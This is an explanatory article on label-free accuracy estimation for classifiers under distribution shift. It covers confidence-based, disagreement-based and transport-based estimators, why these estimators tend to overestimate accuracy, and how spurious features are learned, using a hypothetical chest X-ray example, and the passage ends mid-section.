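# When accuracy estimates made without labels fail: large shifts, broken spurious correlations, unseen groups and adversarial data

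## What the estimators compute and what they assume

A label-free accuracy estimator predicts how often a trained classifier is right on new, unlabelled data. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Measuring accuracy directly requires correct labels, which in many deployments are expensive or arrive late. A deployed system has plenty of inputs and classifier outputs, and researchers have proposed many ways of estimating accuracy from these, the best known between 2021 and 2023. The task is also called unsupervised accuracy estimation, out-of-distribution performance prediction and automatic model evaluation.

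Developers can measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled data kept out of training, and that figure holds for new data that resembles the old. It stops being valid under distribution shift, which is any difference between the old data and the new in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels are meant for this case.

Suppose that a hospital, A, has trained a classifier to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "clear". On labelled images that A kept out of training, the classifier is right 90% of the time. A second hospital, B, installs it. B has other scanners and other patients, and a growing folder of X-rays that no radiologist has read. A's labelled images are the source here and B's unlabelled ones the target, and B would like to know what accuracy it is getting. (Both hospitals are invented, and so are their figures.)

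### Confidence and calibration

For each image, the classifier's neural network computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is its confidence, written c(x) for an input x.

A classifier is calibrated on a set of data if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the predictions it makes with that confidence is correct. For example, it gets 80% of the images it classifies with confidence 0.8 right. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that a calibrated classifier's mean confidence over the whole set equals its accuracy. Anyone who knew that a classifier was calibrated on the target could therefore compute its accuracy from its outputs alone.

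Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and temperature scaling is the usual correction. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before the softmax is applied. Developers choose the temperature on labelled source data so that the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The division changes the confidence but not the order of the scores, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

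However, the temperature is fitted on source labels, so the resulting calibration need not carry over to the target. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give this as the reason why estimators that depend on calibration typically do badly under shift. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) isolates the mechanism in graph neural networks, which classify items linked in a network. As a synthetic shift grows, true accuracy falls, but the source-fitted temperature stays tuned to the old accuracy. The paper also finds that a single temperature would have been enough to calibrate the model on every dataset tested if the target accuracy were known, but that accuracy is what the estimators are meant to find.

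### Covariate shift and label shift

Two special cases of shift recur in the literature, largely because the estimation problem has a clean solution in each. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels does not, so p(x) differs between source and target while p(y|x) stays the same. B's patients may be older than A's, for example, but any given X-ray is as likely to mean pneumonia at B as at A. In label shift, the class mix p(y) changes while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, B might be having an outbreak, with many more pneumonia cases that look the same as A's. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses this standard definition of label shift.

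Under covariate shift, one can estimate accuracy on B by weighting each of A's labelled images by the ratio p_target(x)/p_source(x) and computing the weighted share of correct predictions. This works only if the source contains every kind of image that appears in the target. Under label shift, the weights are ratios of class frequencies. For example, if 20% of A's images show pneumonia, and the classifier gets 74% of those and 94% of the clear ones right, its accuracy on A is 90%. If half of B's images show pneumonia, its accuracy there is 0.5 × 74% + 0.5 × 94%, or 84%. B's share of pneumonia is unknown without labels, but standard techniques can recover it from the classifier's outputs if the shift really is a label shift.

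That condition is hard to check. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods still commonly assume p(y|x) is fixed, and it addresses the case where a population change and a data fault occur together.

### Four estimates from ten X-rays

You can use the estimators below without deciding which kind of shift has occurred. They need the classifier's outputs on the target and some labelled source data, and the disagreement estimate also needs a second model. The table lists ten of B's X-rays, but a real batch should be far larger because chance has a large effect on results from ten images. The last column shows what a radiologist would find later, and no estimator uses it.

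| X-ray | Confidence | Second model's prediction | Classifier's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | same | right |
| 2 | 0.97 | same | wrong |
| 3 | 0.95 | same | right |
| 4 | 0.92 | same | right |
| 5 | 0.90 | same | wrong |
| 6 | 0.85 | same | right |
| 7 | 0.80 | same | right |
| 8 | 0.72 | different | wrong |
| 9 | 0.65 | different | right |
| 10 | 0.55 | same | wrong |

The classifier gets six of the ten right, so its true accuracy on the batch is 60%. On A's held-out images, its accuracy is 90% and its mean confidence is 94%.

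Average confidence (AC) is the simplest estimator. It is the mean confidence over the n target inputs:

AC = (1/n) × [c(x₁) + c(x₂) + … + c(xₙ)]

The ten confidences add up to 8.30, so AC estimates the accuracy at 83%. The estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the target. It can also be right without calibration, since overconfidence on some images may cancel underconfidence on others. On B's batch, the classifier is wrong at confidences of 0.97 and 0.90, and nothing cancels this overconfidence.

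The difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed as an improvement, starts from the accuracy on the source and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

DoC = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean target confidence)

For hospital B this is 90 − (94 − 83), or 79%. DoC assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as mean confidence does, so the gap between them must be the same on the target as on the source. It does not require calibration on either. The gap is 4 points at A and 23 on B's batch, so DoC is 19 points too high. If the model were perfectly calibrated on the source, DoC would equal AC, because the source accuracy and the mean source confidence would cancel. The benchmark results of Garg and colleagues support this fairly well. After temperature scaling, the average errors of the two estimators are within a point of each other in 17 of 20 groups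 of shifts. Guillory and colleagues also describe a version of DoC that fits a regression on labelled examples of other shifts, but later comparisons mostly use the plain formula because such examples are rarely available.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, replaces the mean with a count. One first looks for a threshold t on the labelled source data such that the share of source inputs with confidence above t equals the source accuracy. The estimate is then the share of target inputs above the same threshold:

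ATC = share of target inputs with c(x) > t

Suppose 90% of A's images have a confidence above 0.75. Then t is 0.75, seven of B's ten images have a confidence above it, and ATC estimates the accuracy on B at 70%. Garg and colleagues also tried replacing confidence with negative entropy, which uses all the class probabilities instead of just the highest. This version usually performed slightly better.

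ATC's estimate is exact when there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct predictions below it, because the two cancel out. Fitting the threshold guarantees this balance on the source. On B's batch, X-rays 2 and 5 are wrong above the threshold and only X-ray 9 is right below it, so the estimate is one image too high. ATC therefore assumes that the threshold stays valid on the target. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the target in principle has its own threshold, and that they found only through experiments that the source's threshold works so well.

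The disagreement estimate needs no confidence at all. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that the rate at which the two copies differ on unlabelled test data comes close to the error rate. As an accuracy:

disagreement estimate = 1 − share of target inputs on which the two models differ

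The second model departs from the first on two of B's ten images, so the estimate is 80%.

Disagreement between models does not by itself determine their error. If two models each have error rate ε, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement and error rates are equal in expectation when the ensemble, meaning all the models that different seeds would produce, is calibrated. For example, if 80% of these models would label a type of X-ray as pneumonia and 20% as clear, two models drawn at random disagree on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of X-rays of this type do show pneumonia, so a model drawn at random is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

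With two classes and equally accurate models, the equality means that each model shares half of its errors with the other. On B's batch each model makes four errors, and three of them are the same (X-rays 2, 5 and 10), so the accuracy estimate is too high. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure for any second model that repeats the first one's mistakes. A smaller overestimate can occur even without a shift. For pairs of models trained on the same data, Jiang and colleagues typically measured a true error between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

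Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, doubt that the theorem is very useful in practice. In their reproduction, the ensemble's calibration could get worse as disagreement rose, which is when one would most want to rely on it. The theorem is still valid, but checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on a new dataset, and so whether the theorem applies, requires labels.

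Some papers mix up error and accuracy when they present these formulas. Garg and colleagues introduce AC as an estimate of error, but their formula is mean confidence, which estimates accuracy. Their formula for DoC adds the change in confidence to the source error, so a loss of confidence would lower the estimated error. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) also describes mean confidence as an estimated error. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents AC, DoC and ATC as accuracies throughout, as above.

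### Agreement-on-the-line and optimal transport

The next method uses a collection of models. It builds on accuracy-on-the-line, a pattern that earlier researchers found on many benchmarks. When they plotted the source accuracy of many models against their target accuracy, the points fell close to a straight line. The line fits best after a probit transform of both axes, which replaces each accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The line gives an estimate of a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels.

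Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their procedure is to compute, for every pair of models in the collection, the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs on which the two agree. A linear regression on the transformed shares gives a slope a and an intercept b:

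Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

The simpler of the two estimators, ALine-S, estimates a model's target accuracy by substituting its source accuracy for the source agreement in this equation. ALine-D also uses the target agreement between each pair of models. Each pair gives one equation in two unknown target accuracies, and ALine-D solves these equations together by least squares, which requires at least three models. ALine-D was usually more accurate than ALine-S.

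The two lines can be very close, as in their published figures for photographs with artificial fog. The agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239, and the accuracy line has a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228. For a model with 90% accuracy on clean photographs, the agreement line predicts 81% accuracy in fog and the accuracy line predicts 80%.

The method assumes that the agreement line and the accuracy line coincide. Users can check part of this assumption without labels, which they can't do with the other methods, by seeing whether the agreements lie on a line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, a straight line explained only 23% of the variance in target agreement and 26% of the variance in accuracy. The rest of the assumption, that a well-fitting agreement line has the same slope and intercept as the accuracy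 line, has been observed but not proved. It held for neural networks across the benchmarks that Baek and colleagues examined, but failed for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older kinds of model. A user with a single network can still apply the method by saving copies of it at intervals during training, though the estimate is then less precise.

Lu, Qin and colleagues introduced confidence optimal transport (COT) in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023). COT estimates error as the minimum total cost of moving the classifier's probability vectors on the target onto the mix of labels in the source, and the estimated accuracy is one minus that cost. It assumes that the class mix is about the same in source and target, and its accuracy estimate is never higher than AC's. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors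 in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that a related transport estimate mostly stayed within 10 points of the true value on radar data and degraded less than AC when the predicted class mix drifted from the true one.

### Why every estimator fails on some shift

Each of these conditions involves the target labels, and a result of Garg and colleagues explains why no method can avoid this. Suppose we know the exact distributions of the labelled source data and the target inputs. Without further assumptions about the classifier or the shift, this knowledge determines the target accuracy if and only if it determines the target's label rule, p_target(y|x). If we know the rule, we can compute any classifier's accuracy. Conversely, suppose two different label rules are both compatible with what we know. In a two-class problem, we can build a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the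 first rule gives class 1 a higher probability than the second rule does, and class 1 wherever the first rule gives it a lower one. This classifier errs more often under the first rule, but the source data and target inputs are the same under both, so we can't use them to determine which accuracy is correct.

An estimator is a calculation on the source data, the trained models and the target inputs. If two situations agree in all of these, the calculation gives the same answer in both. Suppose B's X-rays are compatible with one label rule under which the classifier is 90% accurate and another under which it is 60% accurate. Any single estimate is then at least 15 points off under one of the two rules, and collecting more unlabelled X-rays does not reduce this minimum error. For classifiers that output a set of candidate labels, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction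 Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly proves that more unlabelled inputs determine the input distribution more precisely without revealing which label rule produced the data.

Even simple shifts can make accuracy impossible to determine from unlabeled inputs. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the source inputs form two overlapping bell curves, one per class, and the proportions of the two curves change in the target. This could be label shift, where each curve still belongs to its class and one class has become more common. It could also be covariate shift, where an input in the overlap has the same odds of belonging to each class as it did in the source. The target inputs have the same distribution in both cases, but the classifier's error rate differs, so a method that is correct for one shift is wrong for the other.

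The theorem is a worst-case result, proved with a classifier constructed for that purpose. It does not establish how often real shifts behave this way, and the same paper shows that ATC's estimates come within a few points of the true accuracy on many benchmarks. The theorem does rule out an estimator that needs no assumptions. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) argue in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that anyone who uses one of these estimators because it did well in experiments implicitly assumes that whatever made it work there will also hold for the next shift.

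### Average error, coverage and overestimation

Researchers mostly judge an estimator by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy over many shifts. Papers differ in what they average over. Garg and colleagues fix the model and average over target datasets, while Baek and colleagues fix the dataset and average over models. Some papers don't report this distance. Xie and colleagues, for example, measure how closely a score correlates with accuracy across test sets. Even a perfectly correlated score may not be an accuracy estimate, and converting it into one requires labelled data from some source.

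Two further measures matter more to someone who must act on a single estimate. Overestimation is the amount by which the estimated accuracy exceeds the true accuracy. On B's ten X-rays, it is 23 points for AC, 20 for the disagreement estimate, 19 for DoC and 10 for ATC. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the estimated accuracy is no higher than the true accuracy.

An estimator can have a low MAE and still do poorly on both measures. Suppose an estimator used at twenty hospitals is off by one point at eighteen of them, nine times too high and nine times too low, and is 25 points too high at the other two. Its MAE is (18 × 1 + 2 × 25)/20, or 3.4 points, which would look respectable. Its coverage is nine out of twenty, or 45%. Subtracting five points from every estimate as a precaution would raise the coverage to 90%, but the estimates for the last two hospitals would still be 20 points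 too high, and those hospitals could not tell this from their estimates.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared three established estimators over a wide range of shifts. They found that the estimates were accurate on average but usually too high, and that the overestimates grew as the true accuracy fell.

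## Judging an estimate when the shift is large

Rosenfeld and Garg drew this conclusion from 11 image benchmarks that cover very different shifts. In some, the target images are satellite photographs taken a few years after the training images, or tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In others, a network trained on photographs must classify sketches, or one trained on computer renderings must classify real objects. They trained standard networks (ResNets and DenseNets) in several ways, applied temperature scaling on the source, and recorded each estimator's output for each target. Each data point is one source–target pair under one training method.

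### How often the estimates were too high

| Estimator | MAE (points) | Coverage | Mean overestimation where the estimate was too high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC (entropy version) | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would have a coverage of about 50%. Here, overestimates were both more common and larger than underestimates. ATC was too high on 70% of the data points, by 8.4 points on average, which accounts for 5.9 of its 6.7 points of MAE. It was therefore too low by less than 3 points on average on the remaining 30%. By the same calculation, AC's underestimates averaged less than 2 points.

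The table leaves out domain-adversarial training, which also trains the network on the unlabelled target inputs and penalises it whenever a second network can identify those inputs from the first network's internal features. Coverage was even lower for these networks, at 18% for ATC and COT and under 2% for AC and DoC. Adapting a model this way may well improve it, but is no reason to trust an estimate of its accuracy more.

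Overestimates naturally grow as the true accuracy falls. If someone simply reports the source accuracy as the estimate for the target, that estimate is too high by exactly the amount that accuracy has fallen. An estimator that detects only part of the fall is too high by the rest. This is hard to correct for because the size of the overestimate varies with the true accuracy, which the user doesn't know. An estimate of 85% might come from a target on which the classifier is 84% accurate, or from one on which it is 55% accurate.

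*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* found the same pattern in 2026 with another kind of sensor. Its data are 71 radar recordings of the sea, made over three days in 2022 in varying waves. For each of eight source recordings, the researchers trained a detector on that recording and used the other 70 as targets. They averaged the estimation errors within bands of true error rate and weighted the bands equally, so a few severe failures count as much as many mild cases. By this measure, AC was off by 32 points on the two-class task, DoC by 31 and ATC by 27. The estimates got worse as the true error rate rose, and at high error rates they mostly overstated accuracy.

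An obvious remedy is to subtract a safety margin from the estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg fitted this margin on all the benchmarks but one, making it large enough to reach a chosen coverage, and then applied it to the benchmark they had left out. There, the corrected estimators came fairly close to the chosen coverage but did not reach it, and their average error grew.

The coverage figures describe a set of benchmark shifts, so a coverage of 30% does not mean that hospital B's ATC estimate has a 30% chance of being safe. Researchers assembled these benchmarks to study falls in accuracy, and B's shift is not a random draw from them. B's odds may be much better than 30% if its shift is mild, or worse if it is severe. The percentages also rest on limited independent evidence. All the published shares in this group are multiples of 1/90, which suggests about thirty shifts, each counted once for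 each of three training methods. Many of those shifts come from four datasets that the same researchers built from one photograph collection using one procedure.

Newer work has only partly tested whether the figures hold for large pretrained models. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine older estimators on 18 groups of test sets, but the classifiers were still a small convolutional network, DenseNets and ResNets. Deng and colleagues included vision-language models, which can classify images from a text description of each class without further training, but they measured how closely each score follows accuracy across test sets, not how often an estimate is too high. It is therefore still unknown how often estimates for such models are too high, so the models can't be assumed to have fixed the problem or to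 share it to the same degree.

### Why the outputs can stay the same while errors rise

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, offer a simple model of how an estimator can fail to respond to a large shift. Suppose the correct output for an input x is a weighted sum of its features, with true weights θ*. A linear model has fewer training examples than features, so many different weights fit the training data perfectly, and it takes the smallest ones that do. These are

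θ̂ = Pθ*

where P is the projection onto the directions in which the training inputs vary. The model has learned the true weights along those directions and has zero weight along all others. For m target inputs, collected in a matrix X̃, its mean squared error is

(1/m) × ‖X̃(I − P)θ*‖²

and its outputs are X̃Pθ*. The error depends only on (I − P)θ*, the part of the true weights that the model never learned, and this part does not enter the outputs at all. An estimator that uses only the outputs has nothing to go on.

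In their simulation, each input has 1,500 features. The last 500 are always zero in the source and vary with standard deviation σ in the target. The true class is the sign of the sum of the first and last features. Since the last feature is zero throughout training, the model gives it no weight and classifies target inputs without using it. As σ increased, the error rose while the average confidence stayed flat.

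An idealised model that has learned the first feature's role perfectly predicts that feature's sign. If the first feature has standard deviation 1, the model errs on a share arctan(σ)/π of target inputs, which is none at σ = 0, 25% at σ = 1 and about 40% at σ = 3. Its outputs have the same distribution in all three cases. In the hospital example, B's patients might show a sign of pneumonia that no patient at A had. The classifier has learned nothing about this sign, so it makes mistakes on those patients without becoming less confident.

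This is an extreme case, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A real network rarely has a weight of exactly zero for an unfamiliar feature, so its outputs usually change when the inputs become strange, but the change can make the network more confident. Many networks are built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the raw score of every class is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx eventually stays within one region, where the score of class k is α(wₖ·x) + bₖ. The gaps between the scores then grow linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1.

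Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in 2019 for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear function in the region. Pixel values have a fixed range, so no X-ray can lie infinitely far from A's, and the theorem does not give the confidence at any particular distance. But it shows that confidence in these networks eventually rises as inputs move away from the training data.

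### Projection Norm

Yu and colleagues designed Projection Norm to respond to the part of the shift that the outputs leave out. It compares the parameters of two networks. The starting point is the pretrained network from which developers made the classifier by further training (fine-tuning). The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the target inputs and record its predicted classes as if they were the true labels.
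2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on the target inputs with these labels.
3. Fine-tune another fresh copy in the same way on an equal number of labelled source inputs.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the parameters of the two copies. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

The linear model partly explains why this works. The network trained on target inputs can recover the classifier's weights only along directions in which those inputs vary. As σ grows, the target inputs point increasingly in the new directions, so retraining recovers less of the original classifier and the distance grows. Average confidence stays flat over the same range.

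The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 18 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. Averaged over three network designs, Projection Norm explained 97% of the variance in error across the corrupted sets, ATC 94% and AC 92%. Most of the difference came from the hardest sets. With a ResNet, all the methods did well when the true error was below about 40%. Above that, AC and ATC often underestimated the error, while Projection Norm still did well at errors of 90%. Every method did much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where Projection Norm explained 60% of the variance and ATC 52%.

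Users cannot apply the 40% mark as a limit, because it comes from one dataset and because checking which side of it a deployment falls on requires the error rate they are trying to estimate.

Projection Norm needs labelled examples of other shifts to convert its distance into an accuracy estimate, and it needs a fairly large target sample. On CIFAR-100, the variance explained fell from 94% with 1,000 target images to 47% with 100. The method responds to any difference between source and target, including harmless ones, so it tends to predict too much error when only the class mix has changed. It still badly underestimates the error when someone has deliberately altered the inputs.

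The 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues qualifies the original claim that Projection Norm outperforms existing methods. Projection Norm did beat ATC on corrupted CIFAR images, the kind of data it was originally tested on, with a mean absolute error of 5.1 points against 14.1 for the 10-class version and 12.3 against 19.5 for the 100-class version. On satellite images, however, its error was 22.2 points and ATC's was only 2.6. Its average error over all 18 groups was 10.5 points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 7.7 for COT.

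The other rankings were also unstable. AC, one of the weaker methods on average, was off by 2 points on handwritten digits, while ATC was off by 10. An estimator's published rank is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a new kind of data.

### When several estimators agree

Comparing an estimate with others may not reveal an error, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. For Hospital B's ten X-rays, AC, DoC and the disagreement estimate were within four points of each other, but all three were about 20 points too high.

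Yu and colleagues measured how strongly such errors correlate between methods. For each method, they fitted a straight line from its score to the true error across the corrupted CIFAR-100 sets, then correlated the remaining errors (the residuals) between pairs of methods. Among average confidence, average entropy, ATC and the disagreement estimate, the correlations ran from 0.84 to 0.98. The lowest correlation falls to 0.65 when the comparison includes a method that judges a network by how well it recognises that an image has been rotated. So when one of these methods underpredicted the error on a set, the others usually did too. This is unsurprising for average confidence, average entropy and ATC, which are all calculated from the same output probabilities.

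A short calculation shows how little is gained by averaging. If k estimators have errors with the same standard deviation s and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging four independent estimators, each with spread s, halves the spread. If the four are correlated at 0.9, averaging reduces the spread by only 4%, to 0.96s. If all four also tend to be too high, averaging does not correct that bias.

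Projection Norm's residuals were almost unrelated to those of the other methods, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.05. It therefore adds more information to a confidence score than a second confidence score would, even though it isn't reliably the better estimator. If Projection Norm indicates a large error and ATC a small one, the disagreement is some evidence that ATC's estimate is too low, although a harmless change in the class mix could also explain it.

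A classifier's predictions can also be checked against those of a model with different training data. Li and colleagues use CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. They rescale CLIP's predictions to resemble the classifier's on the target data, then average the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. They score each input by how well the classifier's probabilities match this average, and estimate accuracy from these scores using a threshold fitted on the source data, as ATC does. The method's MAE averaged 6.5 points, the lowest in their main comparison.

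A control experiment suggests that CLIP's independent knowledge explains only part of this result. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random probabilities, the method's error was 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC's, so CLIP's predictions account for about a point and a half of the improvement. Using CLIP's predictions directly as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, worse than the random control. Li and colleagues also note that the method depends on how well the outside model handles the data, and a model trained on captioned pictures may help little with chest X-rays.

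### Checks on the size of the shift

A user can also measure how different the target is from the source, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart. Hospital B would mix equal numbers of A's images and its own, train the classifier on half of the mixture to predict which hospital each image came from, and test it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that this classifier found no difference, and an accuracy near 100% means that the two sets are almost completely distinguishable.

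Target data can be easy to tell apart from source data without being harder to classify. If B's scanner prints a different logo in the corner of each image, the test will score 100% even if the pneumonia classifier is just as accurate as before. In a geometric example from Rosenfeld and Garg, the source and target points lie in separate parts of a plane, so a line divides them perfectly, and older theoretical bounds that rely on this kind of separation allow an error of 100%. The true accuracy on the target could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on where the real boundary between the classes runs. Deng and colleagues also observe that the link between the size of a shift and the loss of accuracy is often inconsistent.

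The opposite failure, in which the test misses a shift that lowers accuracy, is more dangerous. If B's doctors use a different definition of pneumonia, the images may look just like A's and the test will stay near 50%, even though many of the classifier's predictions are now wrong. The test is also safer to run on the original images than on the network's internal features. Domain-adversarial training works by making source and target hard to distinguish in those features, so a test on them may find little difference even after a large shift.

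Another check compares the classifier's predicted classes on the source and the target. It takes almost no computation, and the 2026 radar study, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, connects it directly to accuracy. Suppose the classifier labels 45% of B's X-rays as pneumonia, but only 20% of B's X-rays show it. At least 25% of the predictions must be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%, and an AC estimate of 90% would be at least 15 points too high. In general, the error rate is at least the share of predictions that would have to change class for the predicted class mix to match the true one.

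In the radar recordings, AC's error grew with the gap between the predicted and true class mix. But the researchers measured that gap with the true labels, which a user doesn't have. Their practical method assumes, as COT does, that the class mix has not changed. B would therefore take A's 20% as its own pneumonia rate. If B is having an outbreak and 45% of its patients have pneumonia, the alarm is false. B may be able to do better if, for example, its discharge records give a rough pneumonia rate for the same period, because calculating the limit on accuracy requires only the overall rate, not labels for individual images.

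An unchanged class mix, however, is weak evidence that accuracy has held up, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the classifier misses 15 cases of pneumonia in every hundred X-rays and raises 15 false alarms, it predicts the right number of cases with 70% accuracy. Both checks fail on the idealised linear model above. With σ = 3, any non-zero value among the last 500 features identifies an input as coming from the target, so the source and target sets are perfectly distinguishable. The model predicts each class half the time, as it did on the source, and is wrong on 40% of inputs. With σ = 0.03, both checks give the same results, but the model is wrong on 1% of inputs.

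## Checking whether the model relies on a feature that has stopped working

A classifier can fail by giving no weight to a feature it needs, as in the simulation behind Projection Norm, or by giving weight to one it should ignore. Suppose hospital A X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Most marked images at A show pneumonia and most unmarked ones don't, so a classifier can do well on A's data partly by using the mark. The mark is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the label in the source data but may not be in the target data. If hospital B uses its portable machine for routine check-ups, most marked images there show clear lungs, and the mark pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer.

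A model's accuracy can fall even if the model doesn't rely on a feature that has stopped working. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which studies detectors of fake speech, distinguishes two causes of lower accuracy. New recording conditions lower the accuracy of almost any model, including one that has learned the right features. Reliance on a spurious feature lowers accuracy when the relation between that feature and the label changes.

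### How a classifier learns a spurious feature

A classifier can learn to use the mark even when the lungs alone are enough for the diagnosis and the mark is no easier to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed this for linear classifiers, on tasks where the real features predict the label perfectly and the spurious feature predicts it only most of the time. The paper identified two ways in which training still gives the spurious feature weight.

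The first is geometric. Consider the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that these weights have to grow as the training set grows, probably because larger sets contain more hard examples. Using only the real features, the classifier needs weights large enough to separate every image. Call their size ‖w_all‖. Alternatively, it can use the mark to deal with the many images where mark and label match, and the real features only for the few where they conflict. The real features then need a much smaller weight, ‖w_min‖, so this solution is cheaper overall. For a spurious feature with values +1 and −1, its weight w_sp satisfies

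1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

For example, if ‖w_min‖ is 4% of ‖w_all‖, w_sp is at least 0.6. Reversing the mark then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, so a correctly classified image with a score of 1 drops to −0.2 or lower and is misclassified.

The second way comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts the weights in small steps. At the start, every example has about the same influence, so each weight moves in proportion to how strongly its feature correlates with the label. If a spurious feature matches the label in a share p of cases, its weight moves in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95%. Later steps can remove this weight, but the steps get smaller as the fit improves. The spurious feature's contribution relative to that of the real feature falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires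 squaring the training time.

To isolate this second effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious feature matched the label and one whose spurious feature conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, but networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise finds that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the label.

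In extreme cases the network hardly learns the real feature. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, joined pictures of digits to photographs, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane. Either half was enough to predict the class. After training a network on these pairs, they broke the pairing and trained a new final layer to classify the photographs from the network's internal features. That layer was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test, networks that had learned from the images without labels reached about 86% accuracy for one family of methods and 80% for another.

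### A worked example with two features

Garg and colleagues used a two-feature version of this task to study when ATC works. The numbers below are illustrative. Each X-ray has a real feature, the visible signs in the lungs, and a spurious one, the mark. Count each as positive when it points to the correct class. The real feature u is then spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1, so it always points the right way, though sometimes faintly. The mark is +1 or −1, and at A it matches the label in 95% of cases. With weights of 10 and 4, the score in favour of the correct class is

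s = 10u + 4 if the mark matches, and s = 10u − 4 if it conflicts

The classifier is right when s is positive, and its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)). Confidence depends only on the size of the score, so a score of −3 gives 95% confidence in the wrong class. The formula also treats evidence from the lungs and the mark alike, so confidence can stay high after the mark reverses.

When the mark matches, s lies between 5 and 15 and the classifier is always right. When it conflicts, s lies between −3 and 7, and the classifier is wrong if u is below 0.4, which is 30% of the time. Its accuracy at A is therefore 1 − 0.05 × 0.3, or 98.5%.

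ATC sets its threshold so that 1.5% of A's images fall below it. Every matching image has a score of at least 5, so those 1.5% must be conflicting images, specifically the ones with |s| below 1.5, or a confidence below 0.82. Their values of u run from 0.25 to 0.55. The model classifies the images with u from 0.4 to 0.55 correctly, even though they are below the threshold. There are as many of these as there are wrong predictions above the threshold, which have u between 0.1 and 0.25.

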